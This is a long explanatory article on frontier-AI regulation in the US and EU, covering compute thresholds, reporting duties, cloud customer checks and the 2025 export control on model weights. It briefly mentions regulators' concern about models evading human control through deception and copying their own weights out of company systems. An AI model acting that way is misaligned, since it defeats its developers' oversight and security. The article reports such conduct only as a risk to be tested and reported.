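# Government regulation of frontier AI model weights and training compute: reporting, testing and export duties

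## Training compute, model weights and the kinds of duty governments impose

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Since October 2023, governments in North America, Europe and Asia have required, or sometimes only asked, the companies that train them to report large training runs, test models for dangerous abilities, protect trained models from theft, and get permission before sending chips, models or access abroad. Many of these rules depend on either training compute or model weights. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually written as a power of ten such as 10^26. Model weights are the numbers a model has learned by the end of training, and anyone who has the file containing them can run and alter the model.

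### What a training run leaves behind

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a model as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. Training adjusts these numbers by exposing the model to data. A language model trains on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, software measures the error, and each parameter shifts slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) divides training into pre-training, in which the model repeats this process over an enormous body of text, and post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions and improve skills such as coding. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters and processed 15.6 trillion tokens in pre-training.

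Training produces a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training. According to RAND, they need only the architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

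A company that keeps its model's weights private and sells access over the internet (a closed-weight model) can refuse requests, watch for misuse and switch the model off. It can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's machine, and it can't recall the copy, because anyone who has one can make more. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day had leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. A developer that lets anyone download the weights (an open-weight model), as Meta did with Llama 3, gives up the same controls deliberately and no longer has any reason to guard a particular copy.

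A law about weights therefore has to take effect before the first copy gets out. Weights are at least a definite thing to regulate. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a company can centralise its weights on secured servers, while the know-how behind them is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

### Counting the operations

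Training compute is easy to estimate because almost all of the work consists of one repeated step. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations per token. A second pass then runs backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change. That pass costs about twice as much, 4N, since, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains, the computer must calculate corrections with respect to both the weights and their inputs. The total is 6N operations per token. Over D training tokens:

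C ≈ 6 × N × D

The figure of 6N per token comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The European Commission (2025) gives the full formula in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models as an approximation for large models of the standard design.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the estimate is 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion training tokens, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same figure that Meta published. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 38 per cent of the 10^26 threshold at which the first US reporting duty began.

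The formula gives 9.6 × 10^25 for a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens, four per cent short of 10^26. Whether the model is under the line depends on how the compute is counted. The formula leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, compared the formula's result for Llama 3.1 405B with a detailed count, which came to 4.06 × 10^25, about 6 per cent more. The same correction would push the hypothetical model over the line. So would raising the formula's multiplier from 6 to anything above 6.25, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of training, reports that the multiplier typically falls between 5 and 8. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within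 30 per cent. These differences hardly matter for most models. Heim and Koessler observed that the compute of the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a developer whose model falls just below a line will usually cross it with the next one.

A model's design can matter far more than the multiplier. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token activates only some of the parameters, and Erben and colleagues count only the active ones. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds. Counting all its parameters would give 1.2 × 10^26, which is above both.

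A second way to count operations, which requires no knowledge of the model, is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the middle of the usual range, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulators, partly because a developer can show how it calculated the total without disclosing the model's design. A company that rents out the chips could also check the rough figures.

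Neither method determines which operations count toward the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and the Commission's guidelines exclude safety tests and failed experiments.

### Four duties

Reporting is the lightest duty, and it can apply before training, before release or after an incident. An EU developer whose model will cross the compute threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission, whose *General FAQ* states that the duty applies while the model is still in development. The notice takes some arithmetic and a record of the assumptions behind it, and a company that has paid for the chips already knows most of the inputs. Incident reports are harder to plan for, because the company must first notice the incident. For example, the Commission expects developers to report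 the theft of model parameters and a model's copying of its own parameters out of the company's systems.

Testing a model takes more work than reporting on it. A developer that must find out whether its model can help someone break into computer networks has to design realistic tasks, bring in specialists, run the model many times and decide what to do about the results. A developer that tests its own model needs nobody's permission but has an interest in the outcome. An outside auditor is more independent but needs extensive access to the model, and in 2025 the European Commission warned that the field of external evaluators was still developing and that their methods might be inconsistent. A state body may know things about weapons or espionage that no company knows, but it may also want the model weeks before release, which would delay the developer.

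The duty to secure weights is ongoing and changes how people work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for a laboratory's know-how. The lowest two match good industry practice. The highest two can involve isolated facilities, staff vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel, and companies may be unable to take some of these measures without government help. They expect protecting weights to disrupt daily work less than protecting know-how at these levels, since a file is easier to secure than a conversation. Even so, the cost of complying with a law depends heavily on whether it requires "adequate" security or protection against a foreign intelligence service.

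An export licence is the only one of the four duties that lets an official say no. The application takes little paperwork. According to US trade regulations reprinted on the site CustomsMobile, in August 2026 an applicant for a licence to export advanced AI chips had to attach a purchase order and state the chips' total computing power, and the government would generally license no more than the quantity on the order. But the exporter cannot ship until the government decides, and a refusal ends the sale. For a developer, a refusal would prevent it from sending a copy of its model to a planned data centre abroad that was meant to run it.

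### Three triggers

Each duty needs a test for who must comply. A compute threshold covers any model whose training uses more than a stated number of operations. A revenue threshold, which some US state laws add to the compute test, exempts universities and small firms, but it could also exempt a well-funded young company that trains a frontier model before it has sold anything. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do. Executive Order 14409 in the United States, for instance, uses a classified threshold of cyber ability. Capability thresholds come closest to what worries governments, but nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists.

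Governments began with compute mainly because it can be estimated before training. A developer knows the model's size and the amount of training data when it plans a run, so it can calculate the compute and tell the authorities before training begins. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) attributes the use of compute in law chiefly to how easily it identifies potentially dangerous systems in advance. Compute also tracked ability, since researchers had found that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as training compute rises, and lower error tended to bring better performance across many tasks. Because compute also tracked cost, a high threshold excluded small developers without a separate exemption.

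Advocates of compute thresholds made only modest claims for them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", and Heim and Koessler wanted to use it as a first filter to identify models that need a closer look, followed by capability tests to determine which precautions those models need. Later training methods have weakened the link between compute and capability, though how much is still disputed.

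### How US export control works

Export control is much older than AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology, including those with military uses.

The EAR centres on a list of controlled items. Each entry has a code, describes an item and gives the reasons for controlling it. Those reasons and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence. Entry 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment, covers advanced chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), applications to send such chips to China faced a presumption of denial, while applications for many other destinations faced a presumption of approval. BIS can also act outside the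 list by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that a named item or transaction now needs a licence. BIS does not have to issue a public rule first.

Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, an export includes any transmission out of the United States and also the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* page explains that the law treats the release as an export to the person's country of nationality, and that it exempts US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees. In January 2025 the Bureau created an entry for the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, 4E091, in which the E stands for technology. Where a rule classes weights as technology and makes no exception for staff, a laboratory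 in California could need a licence before it gives the file to one of its own engineers, if that engineer is a foreign person.

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to certain items made abroad if they are the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if they come from a plant that depends on such technology. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore need a US licence to go to China even if it never passes through the United States. The rule has a wide scope because most advanced chip production relies on American design software or machinery at some stage.

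The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips count as advanced. It defines TPP as 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and the 2 appears because each step contains two operations. In practice, TPP is the speed on the chip's data sheet multiplied by the bit length. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, which was the main threshold in the 2023 rule. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion, so its TPP is 4,992, just above the threshold. The H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. The rule also covered some chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre was high enough.

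TPP, which measures how fast one chip can work, is easy to confuse with training compute, which measures how much work went into one model. TPP also gives a 16-bit operation twice the weight of an 8-bit one, whereas the European Commission tells developers to count every operation equally when calculating training compute.

### What it takes to undo a rule

Several of the rules since 2023 did not last long, and their legal form explains a good deal of that. From hardest to undo to easiest, the usual order is this:

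| Instrument | Who makes it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Statute (including an EU regulation such as the AI Act) | A legislature | The legislature passes another law, or a court strikes it down |
| Agency rule | An agency, using powers from a statute | The agency issues a new rule, or a legislature or court overturns it |
| Executive order | A president | The same president or a successor signs another order |
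| Voluntary agreement | A company and a government | Either side walks away |

An executive order can bind private companies only if it relies on a statute. The reporting duty of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, but it ended when a new president revoked the order in January 2025. Agency rules are normally harder to undo, because a US agency must usually publish a proposal and consider comments before making or repealing a rule. Export controls are an exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security told critics in 2023 that the 2018 statute allows it to impose controls without proposing them first, and it can remove them the same way. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the control on model weights that it had published four months earlier.

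Statutes can also allow for later changes. The AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations but provides for updates as the technology develops. The Commission issues the guidelines on how developers should count compute towards that threshold, and it can amend or withdraw them without a vote in Parliament.

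## The first US reporting duty, October 2023 to January 2025

Before the US government required AI companies to report anything, it asked them to make voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

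The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the companies' promises, several of which resemble later legal duties. The companies agreed to red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the firm attack a model to find flaws and dangerous abilities. The testers would check whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The companies would publish the results, except for anything too dangerous to disclose. They would also treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff who needed it for their jobs, and run a programme to detect insider threats. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2.

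The commitments were probably not directly enforceable because they were neither a statute nor a regulation, as Orzechowski, Wray and Shao pointed out in *Biden administration secures commitment* (2023). Some called for outside oversight without naming an auditor, the Associated Press noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suggested in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the Federal Trade Commission might enforce them indirectly by treating a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. Even a company that kept every promise could train a new model without first telling the government. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies meant them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into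 force.

### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Most of the order assigned tasks to federal agencies, including a report on openly published weights. But Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose reporting duties on private companies under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

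The duties applied to companies developing, or showing an intention to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, and works across many contexts. The model also had to perform very well, or be easily modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if the developer added safeguards to the version it sold.

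Since a developer can't test the abilities of a planned model, Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary to define technical conditions for reporting and set provisional ones. The general threshold for models was 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences, it was 10^23. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, a biological model with 10 billion parameters reaches 10^23 operations after about 1.7 trillion tokens.

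The order also covered computing clusters, whoever owned them. A cluster counted if its machines sat in a single data centre, were linked by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that maximum takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 16-bit precision, or about 50,000 at 8-bit precision, where each chip runs twice as fast. The order did not specify a precision. The cluster threshold was reasonably consistent with the model threshold of 10^26 operations, which a cluster of exactly this size would perform in 29 days at 40 per cent of its peak.

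The owner of such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A developer had to report, on an ongoing basis, on:

- current and planned training, and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and possessed the model's weights, and the physical and digital security around them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response

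The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report, and one with weak security only had to describe its security measures. Section 4.2 gave the government information about testing and security but set no minimum standard for either. It also set no penalty, so any penalty for failing to report had to come from the 1950 Act.

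### The survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to disclose. The Defense Production Act generally keeps such answers confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge what the government learned.

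The test results may have been difficult to compare, because companies had committed to a set of categories for their safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard, as Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". Reports under Section 4.2 could give the government some of that information, but the section gave no official the power to delay a release.

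A single survey also goes out of date quickly. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. Anyone covered would have to email the Bureau by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January if they were conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring or developing a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The Bureau would reply with questions on the subjects listed in the order and on anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to a request for clarification, though it could ask for more time to clarify.

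The rule covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and any individual in the United States. It also covered universities and other non-profit bodies. It had no revenue threshold, though the Bureau thought the cost of computing power would keep small organisations out of its scope.

Several technical changes mattered more than they might seem to:

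| | Order of October 2023 | Proposal of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a developer's report | A potential dual-use foundation model, provisionally one above 10^26 operations | Any AI training run above 10^26 operations |
| Biological models | 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Where a cluster's machines are | In a single data centre | Anywhere, if the network is fast enough |
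| Network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster's peak speed | 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20, "without sparsity" |

Under the order, a company could have divided a very large cluster between two neighbouring data centres and argued that neither half met the reporting threshold. The proposal would have counted the two halves as one cluster if the links between them were fast enough, but its higher network speed requirement also excluded slower clusters that the order had covered. The proposal also specified that computing capacity be measured "without sparsity". Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and manufacturers advertise a higher top speed for calculations that allow this. The added words settled which data-sheet figure to use, as the Bureau would ignore the higher one.

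It also defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, but left open whether a developer should add the compute used for fine-tuning to that used for pre-training. A company that spent 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 2 × 10^25 on later reinforcement learning would have crossed the threshold only if the two counted as one training run.

The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that reporting would take new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The Bureau acknowledged that all or virtually all models then in use fell below 10^26. The duty was aimed at the next generation, and its value depended on whether compute would identify the right models. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written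 for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of compute thresholds.

The reports also raised a security worry because they would have put the locations of the country's largest AI clusters and descriptions of how each developer guarded its weights in one government collection. The Bureau called this information extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

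### What a company planning a 2 × 10^26 run would have filed

Suppose the proposed rule had been in force throughout 2025, and an American company decided in March to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its 120,000 H100 chips can perform a peak of about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run takes 48 days, from 1 September to 19 October.

The dates of the Bureau's replies below are invented because the proposal set no deadline for the Bureau to send its questions. The company's deadlines follow from the proposed text.

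| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | The company emails its first notice. The run is due to start within the six months ending on 15 October. |
| 1 May | The Bureau sends questions. |
| 31 May | The company's answers are due. |
| 10 June | The Bureau tells the company that its answers are incomplete. |
| 24 June | The company's revised answers are due. |
| 15 July | The company lists the run again in its second notice. |
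| 1 September | Training starts. |
| 15 October | The company files its third notice, with the run under way. |
| 19 October | Training ends. |
| 15 January 2026 | The company files a notice for the last quarter of 2025, when the run finished. |
| 15 April 2026 to 15 October 2027 | If it has no further large runs or clusters, the company sends seven quarterly emails to confirm this. |

The government would have learned of the run four and a half months before it began. It might have learned of the cluster sooner, since the rule covered developing a cluster as well as acquiring one, and construction on this scale starts well before training. The April email could be short, with the details following in the company's answers at the end of May. Those would cover the training plan, who would hold the weights, and how the company would protect them.

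The company has no test results to report in May because there is no model to test yet. Suppose it tests the finished model in November and releases it on 1 December. Its next quarterly notice is due six weeks after the release. The Bureau could ask about tests after the October notice, but if its questions arrived on 1 November, the answers would be due on the day of the release, and any request for corrections would come later. The proposal did not require the company to delay the release. The rule would have given good advance warning of large training runs, but it would have been a much less reliable check before release, which was the purpose Buchanan had described.

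### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

A developer based abroad could avoid these duties and still train its model on rented American computers. Sections 4.2(c) and (d) addressed this through the companies renting out the computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), set out how this would work when it was published on 29 January 2024.

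The first part would require US providers of computing infrastructure to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would then have to verify the identity of foreign customers and of any foreign person who substantially controlled a customer or owned at least a quarter of it. They would also have to make foreign resellers of their services do the same and certify each year that the system worked. In *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security compared this to the "know your customer" checks already used in other industries. President Trump had ordered such rules before the Biden administration began, in Executive Order 13984 of 19 January 2021, to make it harder for foreign hackers to hide behind rented American servers.

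The second part was new and came from the 2023 order. When a provider knew that a foreign person was paying for computing that could train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks, it had 15 days to report the transaction. The report would identify the customer and its owners, estimate the number of operations, give the start and end dates, and name the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected its weights and list any thefts of weights or source code in the previous four years. If the customer went through a foreign reseller, the reseller had 15 days to tell the provider, which had to pass the report to the Commerce Department within 30 days of the transaction.

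In one of the proposal's examples, an American company that invested in a foreign start-up and paid partly in computing credits would have to report the deal once it had reason to believe that the start-up would use the credits for such a model. In another, an American company was training a model for a foreign client, and its duty to report would begin when changes made partway through gave it reason to believe that the model would meet the conditions.

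The proposal did not include a compute threshold, which the Commerce Department was to publish separately. Until then, the order's provisional test covered training runs that used more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the order's definition. A foreign company could avoid meeting the test by training more slowly on a smaller cluster.

A provider can estimate the number of operations from how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it usually can't see whether the customer is training one large model, training twenty small ones or answering users' questions. Under the proposal, "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, and the Bureau could infer it from deliberate avoidance of the facts, so a provider could not safely avoid finding out. The i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) asked the government to let providers rely on customers'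 own certifications about their models. That would have made compliance easier for honest providers, but it would also have let the customers with the most to hide prevent a report by certifying falsely.

A violation of these duties could bring a civil fine of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations were crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The Secretary could also restrict or ban accounts for particular foreign persons, or for customers in countries where many people used American cloud services for hacking. A provider with a good programme against abuse could be exempted from the identity checks, but not from reporting training runs.

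### Did the Defense Production Act reach this far?

According to *House Document 118-75*, the president's report to Congress, the cloud proposal was based on emergency economic powers and on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. The duties on American developers were based on the Defense Production Act, a choice that critics attacked almost immediately.

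Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, objected in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) that there was no national emergency on AI. The objection may be fair politically, but it is weaker legally. BIS relied on section 705 of the Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The section expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, and the passages BIS quoted do not require an emergency.

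According to The Washington Times (2024), Neil Chilson, a technology policy researcher, told a House hearing in March 2024 that the president had no authority to impose the order's obligations on private companies. He also said the order would let the government watch an entire industry for risks unrelated to production, which was the Defense Production Act's concern. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* also called the duty an overreach, arguing in part that nobody had yet proved AI vital to national defence.

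In its September 2024 proposal, the Bureau replied that makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI models and would need the most capable ones to keep up with foreign rivals. The government therefore needed to know which companies were building those models. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure, because the armed forces couldn't use one that failed unpredictably or that an enemy could manipulate. Finally, the Bureau argued that enemies might use such models themselves, so the government needed to know what the models could do before deciding whether to invest in defences.

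The first of these arguments fits the Act well, because industrial surveys count producers and their capacity. The last fits less well. It shifts the question from what American industry can supply to what its products might do in the wrong hands, and on that reasoning the government could survey almost any dangerous industry. BIS planned to use an existing approval for industrial surveys, most of which ask about matters such as employment, supply chains, finances and production, but the new questions would cover self-replication and biological weapons. BIS would ask them every quarter, with no end date.

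No court ruled on the dispute before the order ended. The legal publication Lawfare returned to it in 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was threatening to use the Act against Anthropic. Lawfare noted that Biden had used only the information-gathering powers in Title VII, whereas Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, the Act's main power to compel companies. In Lawfare's view, Biden's use of the Act made it harder to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, but did not make every demand under the Act lawful.

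### The revocation of 20 January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148. The instruction to collect reports from developers and cluster owners lapsed immediately, along with the provisional thresholds, so a company starting a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations the next day did not have to tell the federal government.

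Neither of the two proposed rules had become final. The policy tracker AGORA still listed the developer rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, as unfinished in November 2024, two months before the revocation. Its entry for the cloud rule, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, also listed that rule as unfinished in March 2025. Developers therefore never had to file a quarterly report, and cloud companies never had to report a foreign training run. The only compulsory collection known to have taken place was the January 2024 survey.

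The two proposals lost different amounts of legal support. The order that the developer rule implemented no longer existed, but Section 705 of the Defense Production Act remained. A later president could therefore have ordered another survey without asking Congress for new powers, at least while the Act was in force. According to Lawfare, the Act's most recent extension ran to September 2026.

The cloud proposal lost one of its two legal bases, Executive Order 14110, but kept the other, Trump's own Executive Order 13984. A presidential notice of March 2025 continued the cyber emergency and listed both orders, describing only the first as revoked. PRIA's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) records a further extension to 1 April 2027. The Commerce Department could therefore still require cloud companies to identify their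 foreign customers. The duty to report those customers' training runs had come from the revoked order and would need a new instruction.

The promises of July 2023 also remained in place, at least on paper. The companies had intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and no federal regulation yet did. The AI Safety Institute's testing agreements with developers were voluntary too and did not depend on section 4.2. The export control on model weights that BIS had published earlier in January was binding, and it remained in force after the order ended because it was issued under the export control statute of 2018.

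## The first export control on model weights, January to May 2025

The January control on weights was part of a much larger rule on chips and data centres, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau announced it on 13 January 2025 and published it on 15 January, five days before President Biden left office. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), it would have imposed the first export controls on AI model weights.

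The rule took legal effect on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Comments were due the same day. BIS could set the comment deadline that late because the export control statute let it skip the usual proposal stage.

### What classification 4E091 covered

The new entry on the control list, 4E091, covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The count included pre-training and all later training, such as fine-tuning, but not the collection and curation of data. The September 2024 reporting proposal had left open whether later training counted.

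The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because less capable models were already stored on servers around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make activities that threaten national security, such as developing weapons, significantly easier. BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

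The entry did not apply to published weights, in line with BIS's general practice. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. Small research groups used open models to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies had built many of the leading translation applications on them.

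### A threshold that moved with open models

The control also exempted some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade-law bulletin). A note to the entry excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. BIS reasoned that nobody would have a motive to divert a closed model when a more powerful one was free to download.

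If a developer published a model so good that matching it would take 4 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 would no longer be controlled. The published model could come from any country, so a Chinese company could have loosened the American control by releasing strong enough weights.

A developer could classify its own model, relying on guidance from BIS or on a technical opinion from the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS to decide. The classification would often have been debatable, because the number of operations needed to reach a given score depends on the training method. BIS observed that closed-weight developers had private techniques that produced better models from the same compute. A company using those techniques could have trained a model that beat every open one with fewer operations than others would need. BIS described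 the exclusion as covering only "less powerful" closed models, but a test based on operations could have exempted more powerful ones too. Because the score was an aggregate, a closed model that was mediocre overall but unusually good at breaking into computer networks might also have been exempt.

### Fine-tuned models and models trained abroad

If a company downloaded an open model and trained it further without publishing the result, the new model was closed. The rule still left it uncontrolled if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. For example, a company could add 1.5 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 and export the result freely, even though the total of 1.05 × 10^26 is above the threshold.

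The control also applied to weights that had never been in the United States. Under a new foreign direct product rule, BIS treated a foreign data centre as a plant, its advanced chips as major components, and the weights as the product. If the chips were subject to US export controls, so were the weights. BIS thought nobody could train a model above 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and it had found many foreign developers using chips made with American technology. A French company that trained such a model in France on Nvidia chips would therefore have needed US permission to send the weights to an Indian company. Finishing the training on other hardware would not have removed that requirement, because a controlled model remained controlled after further training.

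### Who could receive the weights

Sending controlled weights to any country required a licence, but a new exception, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, lifted that requirement for recipients based in the United States or 18 other places. These were Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and ten EU members (Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Spain, Italy, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). Companies based in any of the 19 could hold weights almost anywhere if the data centre met certain security conditions. The exception did not cover servers in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

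Where the recipient and its ultimate parent company were headquartered therefore mattered more than where the server was. A French company's data centre in Brazil qualified, but an Indian company's data centre in Paris did not.

Recipients based outside the 19 places needed a licence and faced a presumption of denial, according to the regulatory text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The Bureau's introduction to the rule was less consistent, with one passage applying the presumption of denial to every application involving weights and another giving the favoured destinations a presumption of approval.

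Under an exception in the rule, a laboratory based in one of the 19 places did not need a deemed-export licence to give its permanent regular employees access to the weights, whatever their nationality. It would still have had to check visiting researchers.

Customers who only used a model over the internet faced no new restriction, because they never received the weights. BIS warned cloud companies that if they helped train a controlled model for a customer with a parent company outside the 19 places, there was a substantial risk that the customer would send the weights to the parent's country. The cloud company was supposed to ask about the customer's plans, and it risked aiding a violation if the customer exported the weights without a licence.

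### What a data centre had to do to hold them

Executive Order 14110 had only required developers to describe their security, but the Diffusion Rule set a standard, with a compliance date of 15 January 2026. The text in AGORA required data centres to meet the controls behind FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest general standard for cloud services that hold unclassified data, plus nine additional controls. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

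Operators had to keep the weights on dedicated machines that no other organisation used. They also had to cap each connection to the weights at the data rate its legitimate purpose required. If that cap was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the connection had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as one that only returned the model's answers. For a file the size of Llama 3.1 405B's weights, about 810 gigabytes, the threshold is about 51 kilobytes per second, or very roughly 10,000 tokens of English text per second. A popular chatbot easily exceeds that, so its operator would have needed the narrow interface.

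Operators had to vet staff with unescorted access. They had to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, intelligence services or military of an arms-embargoed country or Macau, and look more closely at people who had worked for companies based there. They also needed a programme to detect insider threats. Operators with the special data-centre status described below could lose it for breaking the conditions, and BIS could deny them chips or licences in addition to any other penalty under US law.

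These conditions were part of the licence exception. A developer that stored its weights only in the United States didn't need the exception, so it could have used weaker security.

### Country groups and chip quotas

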